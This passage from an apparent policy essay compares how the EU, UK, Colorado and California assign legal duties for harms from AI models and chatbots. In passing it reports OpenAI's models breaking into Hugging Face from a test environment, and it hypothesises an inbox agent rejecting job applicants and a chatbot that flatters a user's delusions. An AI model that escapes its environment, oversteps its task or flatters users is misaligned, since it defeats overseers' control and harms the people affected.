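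Earlier drafts were more ambitious. The January 2026 version directed the verifiers to ensure that developers exercised "heightened care" and to certify their models. The Senate's analysis also mentions a rebuttable presumption, which apparently meant that a court would assume a certified developer had taken care unless the victim proved otherwise. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about liability, both opposed that version. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law as enacted and that the Business Software Alliance opposed it, fearing a separate Californian audit regime.

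Colorado has repealed its own duty of reasonable care, and the discussion has moved partly to Congress. A draft Senate bill from September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

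The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The draft appears to be the proposal outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such liability would fit the break-in at Hugging Face well. If Congress made the liability strict, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's models broke in and what the damage cost, but not that OpenAI had built its test environment carelessly. None of these proposals is law.

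### A duty to prevent harm

A UK House of Commons committee has proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The UK has no legislation on the safety of the most capable models, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The report identifies ten gaps, including no power to stop a release, no mandatory incident reporting, and inadequate rules on liability and redress.

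Taken literally, a duty to prevent harm would be far stricter than a duty of reasonable care. No developer of a general-purpose model could comply with it, since somebody will always find a way to do damage. The first gap the committee identified suggests the likely solution. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to define the harms and risks that society will accept. Parliament would settle in advance some of what a court applying the formula would otherwise decide afterwards.

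The committee writes that "no single approach is sufficient" and suggests that five may be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, the duty on developers, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and international cooperation. They partly cover one another's gaps. If a fraudster misuses a model despite good safeguards, the developer has fulfilled its duty but the fraudster has still committed a crime. A foreign developer of an open-weight model is harder to deal with. The report notes that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models, and a British duty would have little effect on a company with no office or assets in Britain.

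Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had taken a similar position in September. Its recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government has not committed itself. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None of them covers who pays when a model hurts someone.

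### Is such a duty fair to developers?

Developers object that "reasonable care" is too vague to follow. A code of practice can make it more specific, as the EU's Code does for the most capable models. But a code reflects what experts thought sensible when they wrote it, and sometimes a whole industry is careless. Judge Learned Hand addressed this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. He held the owner liable even though hardly any tug owners supplied radios, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

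A safe harbour would give developers more certainty, since a company that followed the code could not be liable at all. But suppose the code doesn't mention medication schedules, the company complies fully, and a patient dies. Her family would bear the whole loss, even if the company had seen dozens of similar complaints. The rebuttable presumption that California considered and dropped seems a better compromise. A certified developer would start with an advantage but could not ignore a danger it had discovered just because the code didn't mention it. SB 813 as enacted gives developers much less in return for paying for an audit, so few may do so.

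Hindsight is a more serious problem than vagueness. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought the risk too small to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Instructing them to disregard hindsight made no significant difference. A jury that has just heard how a boy died will probably also overestimate how obvious the danger was.

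Hindsight bias is especially likely with general-purpose models, because almost any harm they cause looks predictable once somebody has described it. A jury can judge the developer's decision instead of the outcome if dated records from before release show which harms the developer considered, how likely it thought they were and why it rejected a safeguard. A developer that avoids looking for risks, so as to leave no record of having known about them, is still liable under negligence law for those that reasonable testing would have revealed.

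Fear of lawsuits could also make developers too cautious. If the $2 million filter that prevents $4 million of expected harm also refuses honest questions from nurses and worried parents, and the answers would have been worth $3 million to them, then its full cost is $5 million and omitting it is not negligent. A court that applied the formula properly would count those refusals. But the nurses and parents would not be in court alongside the injured person, so a developer has reason to install the filter anyway. Safeguards that refuse less can reduce this problem, though a legal standard is unlikely to remove it.

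The objection about other people's crimes is the most specific to general-purpose tools. Negligence law can hold people responsible for misuse that they could have foreseen and hindered at little expense, though not for every wrong they could conceivably have prevented. The original RAISE Act had a sensible version of this limit. It counted harm by another person only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

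Under a limit like that, a developer would not be liable if its model wrote a polite message to bank customers that turned out to be part of a fraud. It might be liable if one account requested 10,000 such messages in the names of forty banks and nobody at the developer reviewed the account, though with an open-weight model there would be no account to review.

Insurance is supposed to help with the remaining uncertainty. A developer pays a premium instead of risking ruin, and the insurer charges less if the safeguards are good. But insurers set premiums using past claims, and there are few so far. A single fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

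Very large harms are the hardest to deal with through liability. Suppose a start-up with assets of $500 million runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $2 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society. But the start-up cannot pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500,000, and it will leave the safeguard out if it considers only its own money. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and the expected harm, and the United States has required something like it from nuclear power stations since 1957, but no insurer will cover $100 billion for one company. For risks of this size, a duty of care needs an authority that can enforce it before the harm occurs, a power SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general.

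## Can the obligations rest on whoever puts the model to use?

An employer who uses a model to rank job applicants knows exactly what it is being used for, while the model's developer is often the last to find out. A legislature can therefore leave the model itself unregulated and name the settings where a bad decision does serious damage, such as hiring, lending or medical care. The obligations then fall on the companies that work in those settings or sell products for them. The EU started with this approach in 2021, Colorado and California have laws that follow it, and the UK has relied on it almost entirely.

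### Why start from the setting?

Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for regulating applications. They point out that task-specific systems mostly help someone make a decision about a person. Whether a system scores borrowers or tenants, the concerns are fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules can cover both. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such concerns in common. A children's story may be unsuitable for its reader, and a legal brief may cite cases that do not exist. Wang and colleagues call rules that cover all these uses "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the uses share only the model and the rules can therefore refer only to technical properties such as size or training computation.

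Testing is difficult for the same reason. The developer of a CV screener can test it on one known task, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to test broad abilities, using questions that often bear little resemblance to real work. A customer's instructions or further training can also change how the model behaves after testing. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, and they criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 for relying on such tests.

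They also expect companies to design around technical rules. Their example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained similar commercial traits with risks that may be just as great. A law that targeted health effects would have covered both methods. Similarly, a rule on hiring applies whether the employer's model took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train.

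The settings in which models are used also change more slowly than the technology. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, and it still requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down, whether a clerk, a formula or a language model assessed the application. If legislators had listed hiring, credit and school admissions that year, they would have little to correct today. But the list would be incomplete, because some harm happens where no institution is making a decision about anyone.

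Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort if regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Rules to address catastrophic risks might qualify, as might a requirement that image generators filter out sexual pictures of real people. They would also look beyond AI companies. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory as well as information, so a legislature can put duties on the suppliers.

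### From uses to models in Brussels

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted systems by intended purpose. A CV sorter was high-risk because its provider meant it for sorting CVs, while the provider of a spam filter had almost no duties. This worked only if every system had an intended purpose, and within months governments noticed that some did not. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, suggested leaving general-purpose systems out unless someone gave them a high-risk purpose. That would have put all the duties on the company that adapted the system. France, which chaired the talks next, proposed that the original providers meet some of the high-risk requirements.

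The member states adopted a version of the French idea on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under their version, a provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted for duties on general-purpose models, then commonly called "foundation models", regardless of how they were used.

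France, Germany and Italy then tried to reverse this. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, because the danger lay there and not in the technology. Under their proposal, developers of foundation models would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. Industrial policy probably played a part, since France and Germany each had a young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would catch up with American developers. The three governments' reasoning was still close to that of Wang and colleagues, who differ in wanting developers to share responsibility for harm.

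Opponents of the joint paper replied that it would place the duties on smaller companies that could neither inspect the models nor change them. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a law that kept the rules on uses and added separate duties for model developers. For example, a recruitment-software firm is responsible for its screening tool, while responsibility for the model inside it lies with the model's developer.

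### How a use becomes high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

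The Act does not treat a system in these areas as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a single format would probably qualify for this exemption. But a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal traits from their data, is always high-risk, so a screener that ranks applicants on their predicted performance cannot be exempt. Having a manager approve each ranking would not change this, because the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them.

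The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. A deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs, and tell workers and applicants that the system is being used.

When a deployer becomes the provider by giving a system a high-risk purpose, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider owes no help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a general-purpose chatbot's terms of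 use may be enough to meet this condition.

Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says such an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. A company that forbids CV screening in its terms but shows a satisfied recruiter in its advertisement would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

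*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that the purpose of an AI agent can also be hard to discern. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear her inbox, and it declines three job applications. Three people have lost their chance of a job because of a system that neither the provider nor the manager intended for hiring.

### Sixteen more months

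None of the Annex III duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force six days before the original deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

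In the preamble, the European Union gave two main reasons for the heavier burden on companies. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and certification. Naming the settings was easier than working out what a company in each one has to do, which will have taken more than six and a half years. The 2021 proposal listed essentially the same eight settings as the final Act, because its drafters could see that hiring matters without knowing about ChatGPT.

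People have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law has restricted purely automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied the restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in cases where lenders relied heavily on its scores. Otherwise SCHUFA could have replied that the lender made the decision, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

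### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this type in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination in settings such as employment, lending and housing. Deployers had to assess each system's impact every year. Developers had to document foreseeable uses, publish an inventory of uses, and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

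Companies complained that the law was vague and expensive, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The original had not yet taken effect, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), so nobody knows whether a duty of care tied to particular settings would have reduced discrimination.

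The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and mostly gives people procedural rights. It covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. To be covered, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

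The law does not cover a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. An employer takes on no new duties by asking a chatbot to summarise forty CVs, but does by asking it to pick the best five. That line is fairly clear but may be in the wrong place, because a summary that leaves out a woman's experience as a manager can keep her from getting the job just as a low score can.

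Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an applicant after a screening tool ranks her near the bottom. The employer was required to give notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days it must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how she can find out more, including the tool's name, its developer and the types of personal data involved. She can have wrong data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the original evidence rather than simply defer to the tool.

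The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 2,000 people apply, a tenth of them ask for a review, and each review takes ten minutes, the employer needs about 33 hours. A large company can easily spare the time, but a small one may argue that it cannot.

The law also divides the cost if the decision was discriminatory under existing state law. Suppose a court awards the applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault because the screener marked women down. The developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A contract clause that makes the employer cover the developer's share is generally void.

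Developers of general-purpose models mostly fall outside these rules. A chatbot that answers questions or generates content does not count as decision-making technology if its use policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer who deliberately uses the chatbot to rank CVs probably can't rely on this exclusion, because it no longer applies once "a person" intends such a use, and that includes the employer. But the chatbot's developer is not liable under these rules for a use it did not intend.

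A company that makes a component has no duties as a developer if another firm built the component into a screener without the company's "actual knowledge". A developer that sells thousands of software firms access to its model does not know what most of them are building, and this rule gives it a reason not to ask.

Enforcement may be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

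The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on explanations and human review, after at least one public hearing. The law takes effect that day, so companies may have little time to study the rules. A court could still delay the law's start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a lawsuit by xAI that was pending when the governor signed the new law.

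### Decisions and companions in California

California has regulated automated decisions through existing agencies. Rules from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, make clear that discrimination law applies when an employer uses an automated tool and require the employer to keep the tool's data for four years. Separate rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency require businesses to give people notice, provide an explanation on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these privacy rules.

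The privacy rules apply only if a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a competent person review the output and make the decision. That would not be enough to avoid Colorado's law. The privacy rules also apply mainly to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $26 million.

| Setting | EU, Annex III | Colorado, 2026 law | California, privacy rules |
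|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Housing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes, but insurers can comply through their own rules | No |
| Health care | Emergency triage, with medical devices under product rules | Yes, but hospitals are mostly exempt | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police and migration | Yes | No | No |

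All three lists include employment, education and credit, so legislatures can apparently name at least these settings reliably. The differences probably come more from politics and the reach of other laws than from a lack of foresight, since legislators already know about settings such as rental housing.

A companion chatbot fits none of these settings, because nobody is making a decision about the teenager who talks to it. Several states have therefore passed laws that cover companion chatbots as a type of service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must take measures against sexually explicit pictures and remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New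 York has required a suicide procedure and regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

California and New York define an AI companion differently. California's definition covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Anthropic's statement that it did not design Claude for emotional support would help the company under New York's definition but much less under California's. The difference matters because people who turn to AI for company mostly use general-purpose assistants.

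California has in effect written a small capability test into a law about services. The wording covers more of the actual use, but it might also cover an assistant that people use almost entirely for spreadsheets. Its operator would then need a suicide-prevention procedure. That seems reasonable, since the procedure is a small burden and the operator cannot tell in advance which user will need it.

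### The UK and its existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK's Conservative government proposed regulating AI mainly according to the setting in which it is used. It proposed no new AI law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The government argued, for example, that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should not have to meet the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients.

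Within a year the same government had doubts about applying this to general-purpose models. In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, it acknowledged that one highly capable model could cause harm in many regulators' fields at once, and that existing law often applies to the organisations that deploy AI, although they may be badly placed to identify or reduce a model's risks. It suggested that new duties on the developers of the most capable models might work better, but did not introduce any. The Labour government elected that July promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but no such law has followed.

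Two and a half years later, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a stronger version of the same conclusion. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those who are.

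Developers can use contracts to pass liability on to deployers. Colorado bans contract terms that make a deployer cover the developer's own fault, but this ban would not help a deployer whom the law already makes fully responsible.

The committee also found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the work. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. A worker flagged this way might have to deal with the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and an employment tribunal.

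The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but the government has not committed to a bill. The committee would put more of the burden on developers, as would the Commons committee's "Guardrails for growth".

### A garden centre with twelve employees

Suppose the owner of a small garden centre has sixty applications for one job. She pastes them into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the five best. She knows her own shop well, but she knows nothing about the model.

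If the shop is in Cork, her legal position from December 2027 will depend on how the chatbot's provider describes its product, even though she uses it in the same way. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, she has arguably changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. She would then have to document the design of a system she cannot inspect, with no right to the original provider's help. If the provider advertises the chatbot for every kind of office work, it may already be high-risk, and she has only a deployer's duties. With a turnover of €2 million, she could face a fine of up to €60,000.

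An owner in Denver would have to give notice and explain a rejection, but could say little beyond the chatbot's name. A business in Sacramento would probably be too small to fall under California's privacy rules, and one in Leeds would have no AI law to comply with. But discrimination law applies in all four places, and can make the owner responsible for a biased shortlist even if she didn't intend the bias.

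She would struggle to find out whether the model is biased. Suppose it shortlists 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. She would need about 900 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that gap from luck at the usual 5% significance level. With 60 applicants a year, that would take 30 years. She would need fewer applicants if she submitted each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, but she would have to think of this test and repeat it whenever the developer updated the model.

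The developer could run that test on 100,000 invented CVs in an afternoon. But it would not know that the owner had asked for someone "energetic", a word that might put older applicants at a disadvantage. The owner knows this but lacks the developer's capacity for testing, a gap we would expect from Wang and colleagues' criticism of testing models in isolation.

The recruitment-software firm between the model supplier and the employer is often in the best position to meet the obligations. It designs the product and may see applications to thousands of employers. The EU's high-risk duties mostly fall on firms like this, and Article 25 requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. This arrangement is sensible, but it doesn't help a business owner who uses a chatbot directly.

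### When there is no deployer

The difficulty is greater when people use a model in private life, because EU law does not count them as deployers. Colorado's law also requires a deployer to be doing business in the state.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether his baby's fever can wait until the doctor's surgery opens. Annex III covers systems for triaging patients in emergency care, so a hospital that used the same model to answer the same question would have a deployer's duties, and the company that sold the hospital the triage tool would have a provider's duties. The father has no such duties, and it would be absurd to give him any. The chatbot's developer also has none under Annex III if it never presented the chatbot as suitable for triage, although the advice may matter just as much to the child.

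A legislature could name medical advice to the public as a type of service, much as California did with companion chatbots. But a father who asks a chatbot about a fever may have asked it for a recipe a minute earlier. The duties attached to medical advice would have to begin when he mentioned the fever, and only the company that runs the chatbot could notice that the subject had changed.

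## How fast can a law be extended to something it did not name?

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to named types of service. Parliament passed it in October 2023, almost eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its categories are based on social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ministers have spent much of 2026 trying to extend it to chatbots that fit none of these categories.

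### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that have duties. A user-to-user service lets people share content, such as messages or pictures, with each other. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. Both must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it, for example by making illegal posts easy to report, as Ofcom told companies in 2024. The third kind publishes pornography and must check its users' ages.

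A chatbot therefore comes under the Act if it searches the web, if users can share its answers with each other on the service, or if it can produce pornography. If the start-up's companion talks to one person at a time, answers from the model alone and cannot produce pornography, the start-up has no duties under the Act, however many teenagers use it. Discussing last night's football would make the companion no more dangerous, but if the start-up added a web search for that purpose, the companion would become a search service and come under the Act.

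Even then, the duties may cover little of what the chatbot writes. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, explains that the duties on search services cover content in search results, and those on user-to-user services cover content that another user may encounter. An answer that the model composes in a private chat may be neither. Ofcom took a wider view in an open letter in November 2024, saying that if one user builds a chatbot and shares it with others, everything the chatbot produces is regulated. Rei-Anderson questions this, and Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises a similar doubt about chatbots that the provider itself controls.

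Grok was on both sides of this line. On X, it posted its pictures under the original photographs, where other users saw them, so Ofcom could investigate X in January 2026. In the standalone Grok app, a man could get the same picture from the same photograph and request, but no other user would see it. In early February Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over such images. It could still examine the app's age checks, because Grok can generate pornography, but those checks are meant to keep children from seeing the pictures and don't protect the women in them.

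### A broad duty and a short list of who owes it

Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible in 2019, when the government published its first plan for the Online Safety Act. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November that he had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty of care (transcript, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). He said he chose the duty because a list would be "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it".

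A duty of care can cover harms that the legislature did not foresee, but it can still fail in the same way as a list of prohibited uses if the legislature lists the wrong services. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, X's duty covered illegal sexual images made by a chatbot, although hardly anyone in 2019 would have foreseen Grok. But the Act also lists the services that owe the duty, and ChatGPT was already in use when Parliament approved that list.

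The drafters in effect chose a list that was too short over one that was too long, and they had a good reason to limit it. These duties are expensive, and a small firm should be able to tell whether it has them. If the Act had applied to every internet service that generates content, it would have covered translation tools and weather apps, and Parliament would have had to write exemptions for them.

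Services on the list may also get uneven attention from the regulator. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to devise the duty of care, told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on removing illegal content and checking ages, two things the Act specifically mentions. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's committee on the draft bill, complained that Ofcom says platforms need not look for illegal content before anyone reports it. Because both witnesses helped to create the Act, they may prefer to blame its disappointing results on Ofcom. Still, a regulator with a general duty to enforce would understandably start with the parts Parliament spelled out, since companies would find those hardest to challenge in court.

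### From a promise to regulations

The government suspected a gap before the Grok scandal. In November 2025 a minister told MPs that officials were looking for gaps in how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Online safety*). A month later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, asked MPs to point out any they had found (Hersey 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Three weeks after that, people were using Grok to digitally undress strangers in images.

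On 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) links this promise to Ofcom's investigation of X. The UK government's *PM* announcement said ministers wanted new powers so they could act within months to protect children online, instead of waiting years for a new Act whenever the technology changed.

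A new Act, or primary legislation, passes through several stages in both Houses of Parliament, where members can amend it line by line. A minister writes regulations, or secondary legislation, under a power in an existing Act. The government added such a power to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill became law at the end of April, about ten weeks after Starmer's promise.

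Section 216A of the Online Safety Act contains the power. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that ministers may use it to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes that the Act gives special weight. It can apply to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Parliament still named a kind of harm and a type of service, but much more broadly than in 2023.

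Using the power has taken longer than obtaining it. More than seven months passed before the government opened a consultation on 8 December. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators and mentions targeted exemptions. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government proposes a new category of AI services overseen by Ofcom and is asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap.

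Providers would have to work out how likely their service is to generate illegal content, and then make this less likely. If a company failed to do so, Ofcom could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. A start-up with revenue of £1 million could in theory be fined £18 million, whereas under the EU's nudification ban a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of two figures.

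The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The standalone Grok app will therefore remain outside these duties for at least thirteen months after the scandal began. The EU passed a binding ban through its full legislative procedure in eleven months, although it was lucky to have a suitable bill under way. The UK's separate crime of supplying nudification tools, which also went through the full legislative process, took effect in six months. Making regulations, which was supposed to be quick, has been the slowest of the three routes, partly because ministers have to work out duties for a wide range of services and many kinds of illegal content, which is harder than banning one kind of picture.

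Regulations may not protect anyone immediately either. The Act became law in October 2023, but companies did not have to comply with its main duties on illegal content until March 2025, because Ofcom first had to write codes of practice. Woods told the Lords committee that this delay still makes it hard to judge how well the Act is working.

### What the extension may still miss

Rei-Anderson doubts that adding chatbots to the list is enough. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of harmful content, so a service's risk assessment has to consider how easily, quickly and widely people can disseminate it. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't disseminate anything, so an assessment limited to those questions would rate a companion chatbot as very safe, even if it spent three weeks agreeing with a lonely man's theory of physics. A separate category of AI services could solve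 this problem if the regulations required assessments to cover different questions.

The regulations could also cover too much. A website such as Hugging Face hosts a very large number of downloadable models, and Rei-Anderson asks whether it could assess what each one might produce. A duty to prevent illegal answers could also lead companies to read private conversations, including those of people who confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know. But if the regulations exempt open-weight models, they will leave out the models that people adapt to make fake nudes. Someone who runs such a model on a home computer is not using an internet service, so section 216A would not cover that use even without an exemption.

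The power is limited to illegal content and crime. Taylor Wessing points out that services do not have to act on content that falls outside the definition of illegal content. A companion chatbot that gently advises a teenager to stay at home may never write anything illegal. Stephenson Harwood gives content that encourages suicide as another example of dangerous but legal material, while the government counts it as illegal. Each could be right in some cases, because encouraging suicide is a crime in English law only if someone intends to encourage it, and it is unclear whose intention matters when a model writes the words.

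At the same time, Parliament gave ministers another power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. They can require services to restrict children's access to particular features, for instance through age limits or curfews, even when the content is legal. This power could cover the teenager's companion but not the lonely man's, because he is an adult.

### Through the hospital to the developer

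The UK government is also seeking powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not about AI but about protecting essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. According to the government, the bill would let regulators designate a "critical supplier" to these services and impose security requirements on it. Such a supplier might be a company that runs a hospital's computer systems.

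Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against cyberattacks by AI and loss of control over it (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). One idea was to have near misses identified and reported. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and that secondary legislation will set the details after consultation with industry.

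In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would give ministers much more than information. The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company used a general-purpose model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The bill would then cover the developer because of where its customer used the model, even if the developer never sold it for that purpose.

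Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. She expected this to leave one real chance to examine it. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month. But at that stage MPs mainly accept, reject or adjust the Lords' changes, and no committee takes evidence on a new clause.

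She also warns that regulation could delay access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Such delays may be harmful, since British hospitals and power companies need good models to find flaws in their own software. But the UK delays occurred without any British law on general-purpose models, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how much delay this clause would add.

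Some Labour members wanted stronger powers. According to its explanatory statement, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would give the minister "last-resort powers" to intervene if AI that a data centre uses or deploys causes an emergency. The minister would not have to know in advance what kind of emergency to expect, but could act only through data centres in Britain.

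### Who can change the other laws?

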